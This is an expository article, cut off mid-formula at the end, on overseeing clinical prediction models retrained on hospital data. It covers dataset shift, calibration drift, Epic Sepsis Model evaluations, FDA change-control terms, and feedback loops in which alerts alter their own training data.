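# Overseeing clinical AI that is retrained on live hospital data

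## What it means for a hospital's model to keep learning

Clinical prediction models are programs that use a patient's hospital records to estimate the chance of an event such as sepsis or death. Developers build them by fitting an equation or a neural network to the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. The hospital then runs the model on new patients, whose records can be used to revise it every few years or, in principle, every night. This makes oversight harder than it is for a drug, whose formula stays the same after approval, because the version of the model on the wards may no longer be the one that regulators or a hospital committee examined.

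The idea that hospitals should learn from their own care is older than the current interest in AI. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, held a workshop on it in July 2006. *The Learning Healthcare System* (2007), the workshop's summary, describes a system in which treating patients routinely produces new knowledge, which continually improves treatment. Participants complained that randomized trials took too long, cost too much and often provided little information about ordinary patients. One of their examples came from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, where researchers used prescription, laboratory and diagnosis records to show that the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) raised the risk of heart attack. The finding contributed to the manufacturer's decision to withdraw the drug. In that case people, not software, did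 the learning, using records that the hospitals had kept for other reasons.

A learning health system is a health system that routinely uses data from its own care to change that care. The institute later promoted a broader definition, from 2013, that also includes incentives, culture and patient participation. *Clarifying the concept of a learning health system for healthcare delivery organizations*, an analysis of the literature, presents both definitions. Few hospitals fully meet either one. According to a 2025 perspective summarized in Weill Cornell Medicine's *Using Data and AI to Create Better Health Care Systems*, building such a system can cost up to tens of millions of dollars, and adoption has been slow partly because records sit in disconnected databases.

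### One prediction, from record to training set

A hypothetical hospital with 10,000 admissions a year runs a deterioration alert, a model meant to warn staff when a patient on an ordinary ward is about to become dangerously ill. A woman with pneumonia is spending her second night on the ward. The model uses the latest vital signs and blood results in her electronic record to estimate a 22% risk of deterioration. The hospital has set the alert to fire at 10%, so the ward nurse gets a message. The nurse calls a doctor, who gives fluids and changes the antibiotic. The patient is stable by morning and goes home five days later.

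Her record shows no cardiac arrest, emergency transfer to intensive care or death, so under the hospital's definition she did not deteriorate. When the data team next assembles a training set, it includes a row that pairs her measurements from the second night with the outcome "no deterioration". The next version of the model learns from that row along with thousands of others.

*Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI* (Curcin, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning health system as a cycle that runs from data to knowledge to changed practice and back to data. People make decisions at every stage. Clinicians have to decide what counts as deterioration and which warning signs anyone can act on, and those decisions determine what the model learns to predict. Retraining is only one of the changes a hospital might make. In the paper's example of a sepsis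 alert, staff track false alerts, response times and deaths. If false alerts are wearing out the nurses, staff may move the alert threshold instead of retraining the model, then check the effect in the next cycle. The paper acknowledges that this cycle is an ideal and that many institutions have only parts of it.

The pneumonia patient's row looks the same whether the alert saved her or was false and she would have recovered anyway. More careful record-keeping cannot remove this ambiguity. It is the beginning of a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change care and so change the data that people later use to judge or retrain it.

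### How accurate the alert is

Suppose that 500 of the hospital's 10,000 patients would deteriorate if nobody acted. In a real hospital, nobody could count these patients directly once staff were responding to alerts, because treatment may prevent some of them from deteriorating. This hospital is invented, so we can choose the figures.

| | Would deteriorate | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
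| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients heading for deterioration whom the alert catches, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it correctly does not fire, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Nurses receive 1,350 alerts in a year, of which only 400 are correct, or 29.6%. This share is low because patients who would not deteriorate outnumber the others by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces 950 false alerts, more than twice the number of true ones.

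Sensitivity and specificity depend on the alert threshold. If the hospital lowered its threshold until the alert caught 90% of deteriorating patients, specificity might drop to 80%. Staff would then get 450 true alerts and 1,900 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 19.1%. Accuracy statistics can't determine whether catching 50 more patients is worth 950 more false alarms, because that depends on the effects on nurses' time and patients' lives.

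Discrimination is how well the model's scores rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not, and it does not depend on the choice of threshold. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient from the 500 with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient from the 9,500 without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

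Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. The digital health glossary of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, gives the example of a model that assigns 100 patients a 20% risk of breast cancer. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of them should have it. In the invented hospital, a well-calibrated model's predicted risks would average about 29.6% for the 1,350 flagged patients and about 1.2% for the 8,650 unflagged patients.

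A model can lose its calibration but keep its discrimination. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the ranking of patients would not change, and neither would the AUROC, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would miss the problem. But a patient whose true risk is 16% would now get a score of 8%, which is below the threshold, and the nurse would not be alerted.

### Locked models, adaptive models and automatic updating

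A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone replaces it. The pneumonia patient's measurements would produce a score of 22% in January and again in December. An adaptive model is one that the people who maintain it update in numbered versions after deployment. The data team might retrain the alert each spring, test the result and ask a committee to approve it. The same measurements might then produce a score of 17%. With automatic updating, software puts changes into use without a human decision each time. The alert might retrain itself overnight and switch to any new version that passed a programmed check.

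The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, divides adaptation into a learning stage, which determines how the algorithm will change, and an updating stage, which puts the new version into use. A hospital can fully automate learning and still have an adaptive model in the sense above, as long as a person decides on each release. Updating is automatic when no person makes that decision.

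The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, places changes on a range by how often they occur. At one end are yearly or rarer changes, where the device is "primarily 'locked'", and at the other is continuous change. The agency is willing to consider automatic changes, but it warns that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such changes can go.

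These terms are used inconsistently, which can easily mislead a reader moving between documents. In its 2019 paper, the FDA used "adaptive" for any algorithm that changes through a defined learning process, which may be fully automated. Its glossary lists "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual machine learning, without distinguishing versions released by people from those released by software. *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Devices*, a law firm's account of the 2024 guidance on JD Supra, reserves "continuous learning" for the automatic kind. Definitions of "locked" differ too. The glossary defines a locked model as one whose parameters cannot be updated, whereas the 2019 paper allows manual updates to locked algorithms. The practical question about any "continually learning" product is who or what decides to release a new version.

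Updates can also be global, with every hospital that uses the product getting the same new version, or local, with different sites getting different versions. Suppose a second hospital also has 10,000 admissions a year, but only 200 of those patients would deteriorate. Even if sensitivity and specificity stayed at 80% and 90%, the alert would produce 160 true alerts and 980 false ones, a positive predictive value of 14%. Staff there would have a good reason to want their own threshold or version. But evidence from the first hospital would then no longer be enough to show that the alert works at the second, which has only 200 such patients a year to learn from. The FDA asks manufacturers who plan local changes to describe the local conditions that justify them.

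Most clinical AI models in use are locked. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) observe in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* that developers typically freeze a model when it enters use, and that there are few examples of periodic updates in practice, though they are possible. The trade publication Healthcare Dive also described the AI devices on the market as locked when it covered the FDA's 2024 guidance. A trade article in DHInsights, *Hospitals ditching “set it, forget it” AI tools* (2025), reports a shift toward tools that keep learning, but its evidence is thin. It cites one health system's note-writing software and a survey in which 40.6% of healthcare organizations had AI-enabled decision support in production, which doesn't show whether those tools change. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, a survey of more than 300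 studies centered on medical imaging, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe systems that improve themselves through their own clinical work as "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability".

These are informed impressions rather than counts. Statements about marketed devices also leave out models that hospitals build for themselves, which a data team can retrain without announcing it publicly. Scheduled or occasional updating is probably more common than the published examples suggest, but automatic updating of a model that influences treatment appears to be rare.

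### The case for letting models change

Whoever oversees the deterioration alert has to choose between two risks. A locked model becomes less accurate as patients, treatments and record systems change, and such failures have been documented. If the alert's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would miss 50 more patients a year without any error message. Retraining, however, may make the model worse. If a retrained version had a specificity of 85% instead of 90%, it would send 1,425 false alerts a year, up from 950, and the positive predictive value would fall to 21.9%.

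Rosenthal and colleagues favor letting models change after deployment. In the usual practice, which they call "linear", developers train a model, freeze it, deploy it and then monitor it. In their alternative, "dynamic deployment", the model keeps learning from new patients and from its users after its initial training while the hospital measures the results, so training, deployment and monitoring happen at once. The signals that drive changes could include readmissions within 30 days, expert review of outputs or the time doctors spend on each note. The changes need not involve the model's parameters, since a hospital might redesign the interface, retrain the staff or switch vendors.

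They wrote about large language models, and part of their argument applies only to those. Such models can learn from user feedback, and their behavior can shift with the contents of a prompt even when nobody alters a parameter. A deterioration alert that converts vital signs into a number has no such flexibility. Their second argument, which applies better to such alerts, is that a model works inside a system of users, screens and routines that changes even when the model is frozen. Nurses who have answered many false alerts do not respond to the next one as they did to the first. Locking the software therefore preserves less of what the original test established than it appears to. They add that hospitals may soon run many interacting models, which would make it impractical to test each one in isolation.

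Rosenthal and colleagues cite early-stage drug trials as a precedent. For more than 30 years, some of these trials have used a statistical model that learns from each patient's result and adjusts how the next patients are assigned to treatment. The comparison is fair but limited, because investigators in such a trial write the updating rule into the protocol and closely follow a small group of consenting patients, while a ward alert covers thousands of patients with much patchier follow-up. The FDA's predetermined change control plans, which Rosenthal and colleagues welcome, apply some of the same discipline by authorizing listed changes in advance.

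Monitoring is the weak point of the proposal, which is conceptual and isn't backed by a trial of a dynamically deployed system. It treats a gradual decline in performance metrics as a clear sign that the system is working badly. That may be right for a model that only writes notes. But a deterioration alert's measured accuracy can also decline because nurses are acting on its warnings and patients are recovering. A system that automatically "corrected" such a decline would be learning to treat its successes as errors.

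Rosenthal and colleagues expect their approach to help less in tasks with a predictable structure, such as reading images, than in loosely structured ones, such as writing notes. They accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in surgical robotics or where no human stands between the software and the patient. By those criteria, the deterioration alert is a middling candidate. A nurse stands between the alert and the patient, but the task is about as structured as clinical prediction gets, since the model takes a fixed set of measurements and produces a single risk.

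## Why an unchanged model loses accuracy

When a locked model loses accuracy, the cause is a change or difference in the patients, their care or the records that feed the model. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. It may grow over years at one hospital or exist from the first day because the developers used another hospital's records. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) treats both cases as the same mathematical problem, comparing two samples, but they need different evidence. Showing that a model has decayed requires measuring its accuracy at the same hospital at two different times, but the best-known failure in this field comes from a study that measured a model over a single period.

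### Four kinds of dataset shift

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of patients' inputs (age, vital signs, blood results) when a patient with given inputs still has the same chance of the outcome as before. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an urban hospital that acquires rural primary care practices and so starts admitting different people. A deterioration alert may give these patients the wrong risks if its training data included few people like them. If it already gives them correct risks, admitting more of them does no harm.

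A model's AUROC can fall even when every predicted risk is right, because patients who resemble one another are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular models. The models' median AUROC was 0.76 on the developers' data and 0.64 on new patients, and about a third of that drop seems to have come from the new patients being more alike.

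Label shift is a change in how common the outcome is. Patients who have the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients who don't, but the proportions differ. An outbreak makes an infection more common, and a mild winter makes it rarer. Suppose that deterioration at the invented hospital falls from 5% of admissions to 2%, the rate at the second hospital described earlier, while sensitivity and specificity hold. If prevalence is the share of admissions with the outcome, then

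PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At 5% prevalence, the share of alerts that are true is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.095), or 29.6%. At 2%, it is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14.0%. The nurses' yearly total falls only from 1,350 alerts to 1,140, but the number of true alerts falls from 400 to 160.

The predicted risks are now wrong as well, although the AUROC has not changed. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Before any measurements are taken, a patient's odds of deteriorating used to be 1 to 19 and are now 1 to 49, so every patient's true odds are 19/49, or about 0.39, of what they were. A patient with the same measurements as the pneumonia patient still gets a score of 22%, but her true risk is 9.9%, just under the hospital's 10% alert threshold.

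Concept shift is a change in how inputs relate to the outcome, so that the same measurements now indicate a different risk. In the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson and colleagues cite a cardiovascular model that became miscalibrated over time, probably because more patients were taking statins. Changes in hospital routines can have a similar effect. In another study they cite, the timing of the order affected a model's predictions more than the result did for up to 86% of laboratory tests. The deterioration alert may have learned that a lactate test ordered at three in the morning usually means a doctor is worried. If the hospital then adds lactate to the tests that every new patient gets, scores may rise across the ward even though patients are no sicker.

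A change in how staff and machines record data can break a model even when patients and their care stay the same. Older troponin tests, which detect damage to heart muscle, were positive almost exclusively after heart attacks. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many conditions, so "troponin detected" no longer means what it did. In insurance claims from more than 18 million adults, the frequency of one in six diagnostic categories abruptly rose or fell by more than 20% when American providers switched standard diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Finlayson and colleagues also describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly lost accuracy when the hospital replaced its data management software. The new software recorded identical measurements slightly differently.

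Several kinds of shift often occur together. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a live model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. In the model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the center extended the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number rose to 136. Among the kinds of patients it had covered before, the number was 22, so the model had hardly changed in quality. Most of the increase came from the added patients, among whom the outcome was presumably much rarer.

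### Calibration usually fails before discrimination

The clearest evidence of decay over time comes from US veterans. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They then ran each model, unchanged, on the next nine years of admissions. Discrimination held steady, but all seven models increasingly overpredicted risk. Van Calster and colleagues report that the AUROC, a measure of discrimination, stayed at roughly 0.75 while the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If a model's average prediction had stayed at 7.7%, it would have been about a quarter too high by the end.

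Overprediction kept growing in the regression models, which add up weighted inputs, but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network, which can fit more complicated patterns. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found much the same for models of death within 30 days of admission. All of these models ran on stored records, where no clinician could act on a score, so they can't have caused the decline in kidney injury. The possibility that a model caused such a decline complicates every study of a live alert.

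EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues report its results for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Surgeons were operating on patients with more risk factors, which raised the predictions, while better anesthesia and aftercare may have reduced deaths. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

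Two simulations extend this evidence to emergency departments. Both ran old records through models that predict which patients the hospital will admit, which can help managers plan beds. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), a model trained on 2016 and 2017 data had a higher AUROC over the next six years (0.875) than in training (0.860), but its average daily error in forecasting beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly between 2020 and 2022. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026), the unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its bed error roughly quadrupled.

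How much a loss of accuracy matters to patients depends on the decision the model informs. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it would have in its original period. This decline is real but modest for a model left unchanged for most of a decade.

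Some models hold up well. Davis, Walsh and Matheny also followed a readmission model at Vanderbilt, which the center had calibrated to its own patients, from January 2018 to March 2022. They found no clear loss of accuracy, except that readmissions may have begun to fall below the predicted number in the last year. They point out that this could mean either that the model was drifting or that care was improving. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues found stable AUROCs for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium models. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, but not enough to change the models' usefulness for decisions. Decay is therefore common but not universal, and a hospital can't assume that its alert will stay accurate for a fixed length of time.

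### The Epic Sepsis Model in the pandemic

In April 2020, weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. According to Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, the alerts had become spurious because COVID-19 had changed the patient population and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection was now often caused by the new virus.

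Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, report that three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, Michigan's hospital acted on nurses' complaints of too many alerts. To check the complaints against data, the researchers counted the sepsis model's alerts at 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the week three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with the week three weeks after it.

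| | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Part of the rise from 9% to 21% occurred because hospitals had canceled planned surgery, which removed many healthier patients and left a sicker group behind. But cancellations alone can't explain why the total number of alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Either more patients were dangerously ill or the model was raising more false alerts, and Wong and colleagues can't tell which because they did not measure accuracy. They add that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, since hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

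The Michigan case is therefore good evidence that an alert can become unworkable within a month. It is weaker evidence that the model's accuracy fell, because it rests on the judgment of the nurses and the committee. The switch-off was also temporary, and the model's first version was sending live alerts again by the time Michigan moved to the second version in late 2024.

### A failure to transfer

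*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021), a different Michigan study of the same model, does not show decay, although it is often cited as an example. It examined 38,455 hospitalizations between December 2018 and October 2019, before the pandemic. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

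The investigators measured the model once, over less than a year, and compared the result with Epic's figures from elsewhere. That design could not reveal a downward trend, and the model may have performed just as badly at Michigan from the start.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the investigators, traced the gap to how Epic built the model, so geography isn't the only cause. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way can score well by recognizing cases that doctors have already spotted. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after the clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, only that the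 two groups defined sepsis differently. Applying the Michigan definition at Epic's development sites would probably have produced some of the drop to 0.63 there too.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* includes Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses and reduce false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and it can't change the AUROC.

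Later results also suggest that the model loses accuracy mainly because it is moved between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of the model across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common. The hospitals ran the same version in the same years, so time was probably not the main reason their results differed.

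### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The original was a regression with the same weights at every hospital. The new version combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients before turning it on. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents recommend this local training and change the definition of sepsis onset to a more widely accepted one. The new version uses Sepsis-3, a clinical standard that combines suspected infection with signs of organ failure.

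In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. Each health system had trained the new version locally. The old version kept running in the background, so the investigators could compare the two on the same patients in the same months. The new version did better at every site.

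Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of Epic's sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the Boston area, without showing clinicians the scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same with Epic's generic version at three nearby Tufts Medicine hospitals. The figures below count each hospital visit once, use the Sepsis-3 definition and set the alert threshold to catch about 60% of cases.

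| Study | Version | Trained locally | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | First | No | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | Second | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Second | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | Second | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

In the new comparison, the old version's AUROC was at least 0.65 at every site, including Michigan, where it had been 0.63 in 2018–19. The definition of sepsis had changed in between, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign that the model had been getting worse.

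The evidence doesn't establish that local training caused the improvement, because the second version also has a new structure and a new target. Wong and colleagues say they can't judge how it would have performed without local training, and the Tufts copy, which wasn't trained locally, performed within the range of those that were. The Tufts team used a somewhat different method, so this comparison is only suggestive. A fair test would run copies with and without local training on the same patients.

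Even with local training, hospitals can need very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have to set its threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts or catch far fewer cases than it expected.

Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the method investigators use. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis Dutta and colleagues used. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.86 when they took one peak score per visit, but 0.62 when they judged each hour's score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hourly method gave 24 false alerts for each true one. These differences are larger than most measured drift, so a hospital comparing this year's accuracy with last year's has to use the same method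 for both. Dutta and colleagues kept the method fixed from week to week and found no drift, but they followed the model for less than six months.

Most problems reported with live sepsis alerts in 2025 and 2026 are of other kinds. The second version gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in that window, compared with 10% at Emory. If a laboratory became slower, the window would lengthen without any change to the model. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), a commentary, cites one large health system where staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations using the second version and more than 100 still using the first.

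### What retraining can repair and what it would hide

When the outcome has only become rarer, the predicted risks are easy to correct by recalibration, which adjusts them to current frequencies and leaves the rest of the model alone. At the invented hospital, the data team could do this by multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 0.39. But recalibration won't restore the old positive predictive value. It doesn't change the ranking of patients, so any threshold that still catches 80% of deteriorating patients will still have a positive predictive value of 14.0%. If the hospital keeps its 10% threshold on the corrected risks, the alert will fire less often, with fewer false alarms but more missed patients, and no adjustment of the risks can avoid that trade-off.

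When the meaning of an input has changed, as with statins or the lactate order, the model needs new weights, which retraining on recent patients can provide. In the pediatric simulation, weekly retraining kept the AUROC at 0.838 in 2024, compared with 0.799 for the unchanged model. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly.

Retraining requires data from new patients, though, and a sudden change doesn't leave time to collect it. In three weeks, the invented hospital would see about 29 patients deteriorate. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that even testing a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases, which the hospital would need 10 to 21 weeks to collect. Michigan's committee could hardly have solved its problem in April 2020 by retraining. Finlayson and colleagues list temporarily deactivating the model among the remedies for such sudden changes.

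Faults in the data need a different response, because the model may be fine. In the intensive care software case, researchers restored the mortality model's performance by changing how they fed data into it. Finlayson and colleagues recommend retraining when old codes can't be translated into new ones, but only after someone has checked the translation.

Retraining without that check can hide the fault. Suppose that a software update renames the field for oxygen treatment, and the deterioration alert treats a missing value as "breathing room air". (Mass General Brigham's sepsis model fills in missing oxygen values this way, which is reasonable as long as the field works.) Patients on high-flow oxygen now look healthier than they are, so the alert catches 340 of the 500 deteriorating patients instead of 400. The data team retrains the model on the faulty records, and the new version gives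 more weight to breathing rate and catches 370. Sensitivity has risen from 68% to 74%, which looks like a success, but fixing the field would have restored all 60 lost detections. If someone fixes it a year later, the retrained model will start receiving oxygen values that were missing from its training data.

Faults in the recorded outcome are harder to notice because the team also tests the model against that outcome. After Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment categories, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, according to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. A model retrained on those billing codes would predict far more severe sepsis, although patients were no sicker. It would also look well calibrated, because the team would check its predictions against the same codes.

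## How a model's alerts change the data it learns from

Like Medicare's new codes, a working alert changes hospital records, but the change comes from inside the hospital, because staff act on the model's predictions before anyone knows the outcome. A model retrained on those records learns partly from the effects of its own earlier predictions. These feedback loops can start in three ways.

### Prevented outcomes, self-fulfilling prophecies and copied labels

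A successful alert may prevent the outcome it predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose alerts do this as a "victim of its own success". It gives the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

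A pessimistic prediction can also come true because it leads staff to withhold care. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Over the next five years, doctors deny ECMO to such patients, who die. The retrained model then predicts a 0% chance of survival. If ECMO improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer be using ECMO to treat them.

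In the remaining kind of loop, clinicians copy the model's output into the record, where it becomes a training label (the recorded outcome that the next version learns to predict). Suppose a sepsis alert fires for a patient who has no infection. A hurried doctor writes "sepsis" in the notes, the billing office codes it, and the false alert appears as a correct one in the next training set. Models that predict a diagnosis are more vulnerable to this than models that predict death, because a diagnosis is partly a matter of judgment. The deterioration alert is somewhere in between. The hospital's definition of deterioration includes cardiac arrests, which are not a matter of judgment, but it also includes emergency transfers to intensive care, which a worried doctor may order because the alert fired.

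A chart review could in principle catch a copied label, because the record is wrong. It would find no errors in the other two loops, because the pneumonia patient did stay well and the transplant patient did die.

### An alert that switches itself off

A simplified example shows how prevention affects retraining. An alert gives a score of 29.6% to the 1,350 patients it flags and 1.2% to the other 8,650, so any threshold between those scores flags the same patients. In this example, the hospital sets its threshold at 20%, and treatment averts half of the 400 deteriorations that would otherwise occur among flagged patients.

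In the first year, 200 flagged patients deteriorate instead of 400, so their observed risk is 14.8%. Deteriorations across the hospital fall from 500 to 300. The model predicted twice as many deteriorations among flagged patients as occurred, which looks to the data team like the overprediction that develops when an outcome becomes rarer for outside reasons. The team retrains the model on the year's records, and the new version gives the same group a risk of 14.8%, which is below the alert threshold. Nurses no longer get the warnings that led to early treatment, and deteriorations return to 500.

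The second year's records contain no effect of the alert, so the next retraining restores the original score of 29.6% and the alerts resume.

| Year | Predicted risk in the high-risk group | Alerts | Observed risk in that group | Deteriorations in the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.6% | 1,350 | 14.8% | 300 |
| 2 | 14.8% | 0 | 29.6% | 500 |
| 3 | 29.6% | 1,350 | 14.8% | 300 |
| 4 | 14.8% | 0 | 29.6% | 500 |

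Over four years, the hospital has 1,600 deteriorations. If it had left the first version alone, it would have had 1,200.

Ordinary testing would not prevent this. Before releasing the second version, the team could test it on first-year patients whose records were held back from training, and it would be perfectly calibrated, with predicted and observed rates both at 14.8%. That is a correct estimate of these patients' risk while the alert is running, but to decide whether a nurse needs an alert, the hospital has to know the risk without one.

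With a threshold of 10%, the retrained model would keep flagging the group, and nothing would go wrong. The alerts stop only when treatment pushes the observed risk below the threshold. For that to happen, staff would have to avert more than 130 of the 400 deteriorations at a 20% threshold, and more than 265 at 10%. Better treatment therefore makes the failure more likely. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh made the general point in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), a conceptual paper with no simulation. They argued that the better a model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to degrade, and they warned that refitting may not be the best response.

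A low threshold gives less protection when treatment helps some patients much more than others. Suppose the 1,350 flagged patients fall into two equal groups of 675, each with 200 expected deteriorations. Treatment averts 180 in the first group, perhaps patients with early infections, and only 20 in the second. The hospital still averts 200 in total, but the records now show a risk of 3.0% in the first group and 26.7% in the second. Even at a 10% threshold, the retrained model flags only the second group, which benefits less from treatment, and deteriorations rise from 300 to 480.

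Keeping old records in the training set slows the loop but does not end it. Suppose the team retrains the simple two-score alert on all its records, starting from the year before the alert went live. After one year of alerts, the high-risk group's pooled risk is 600 out of 2,700, or 22.2%, so the alert stays on. After the second year, it is 800 out of 4,050, or 19.8%, so the alert goes off. From then on, the alert is off for about one year in every three.

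### Where repeated retraining leads

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence what they predict. Its opening example is a bank that charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default.

In the theory, θ stands for a model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of records that results when people use that model. The loss, ℓ(Z; θ), is a penalty for the model's error on a record Z. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the records that the previous version produced:

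θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if this procedure returns the same model. It then fits the data that its own use creates. The two-score alert with a 10% threshold reaches a stable point at 14.8%. With a 20% threshold, it has no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar toy example in which the result of retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

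They prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

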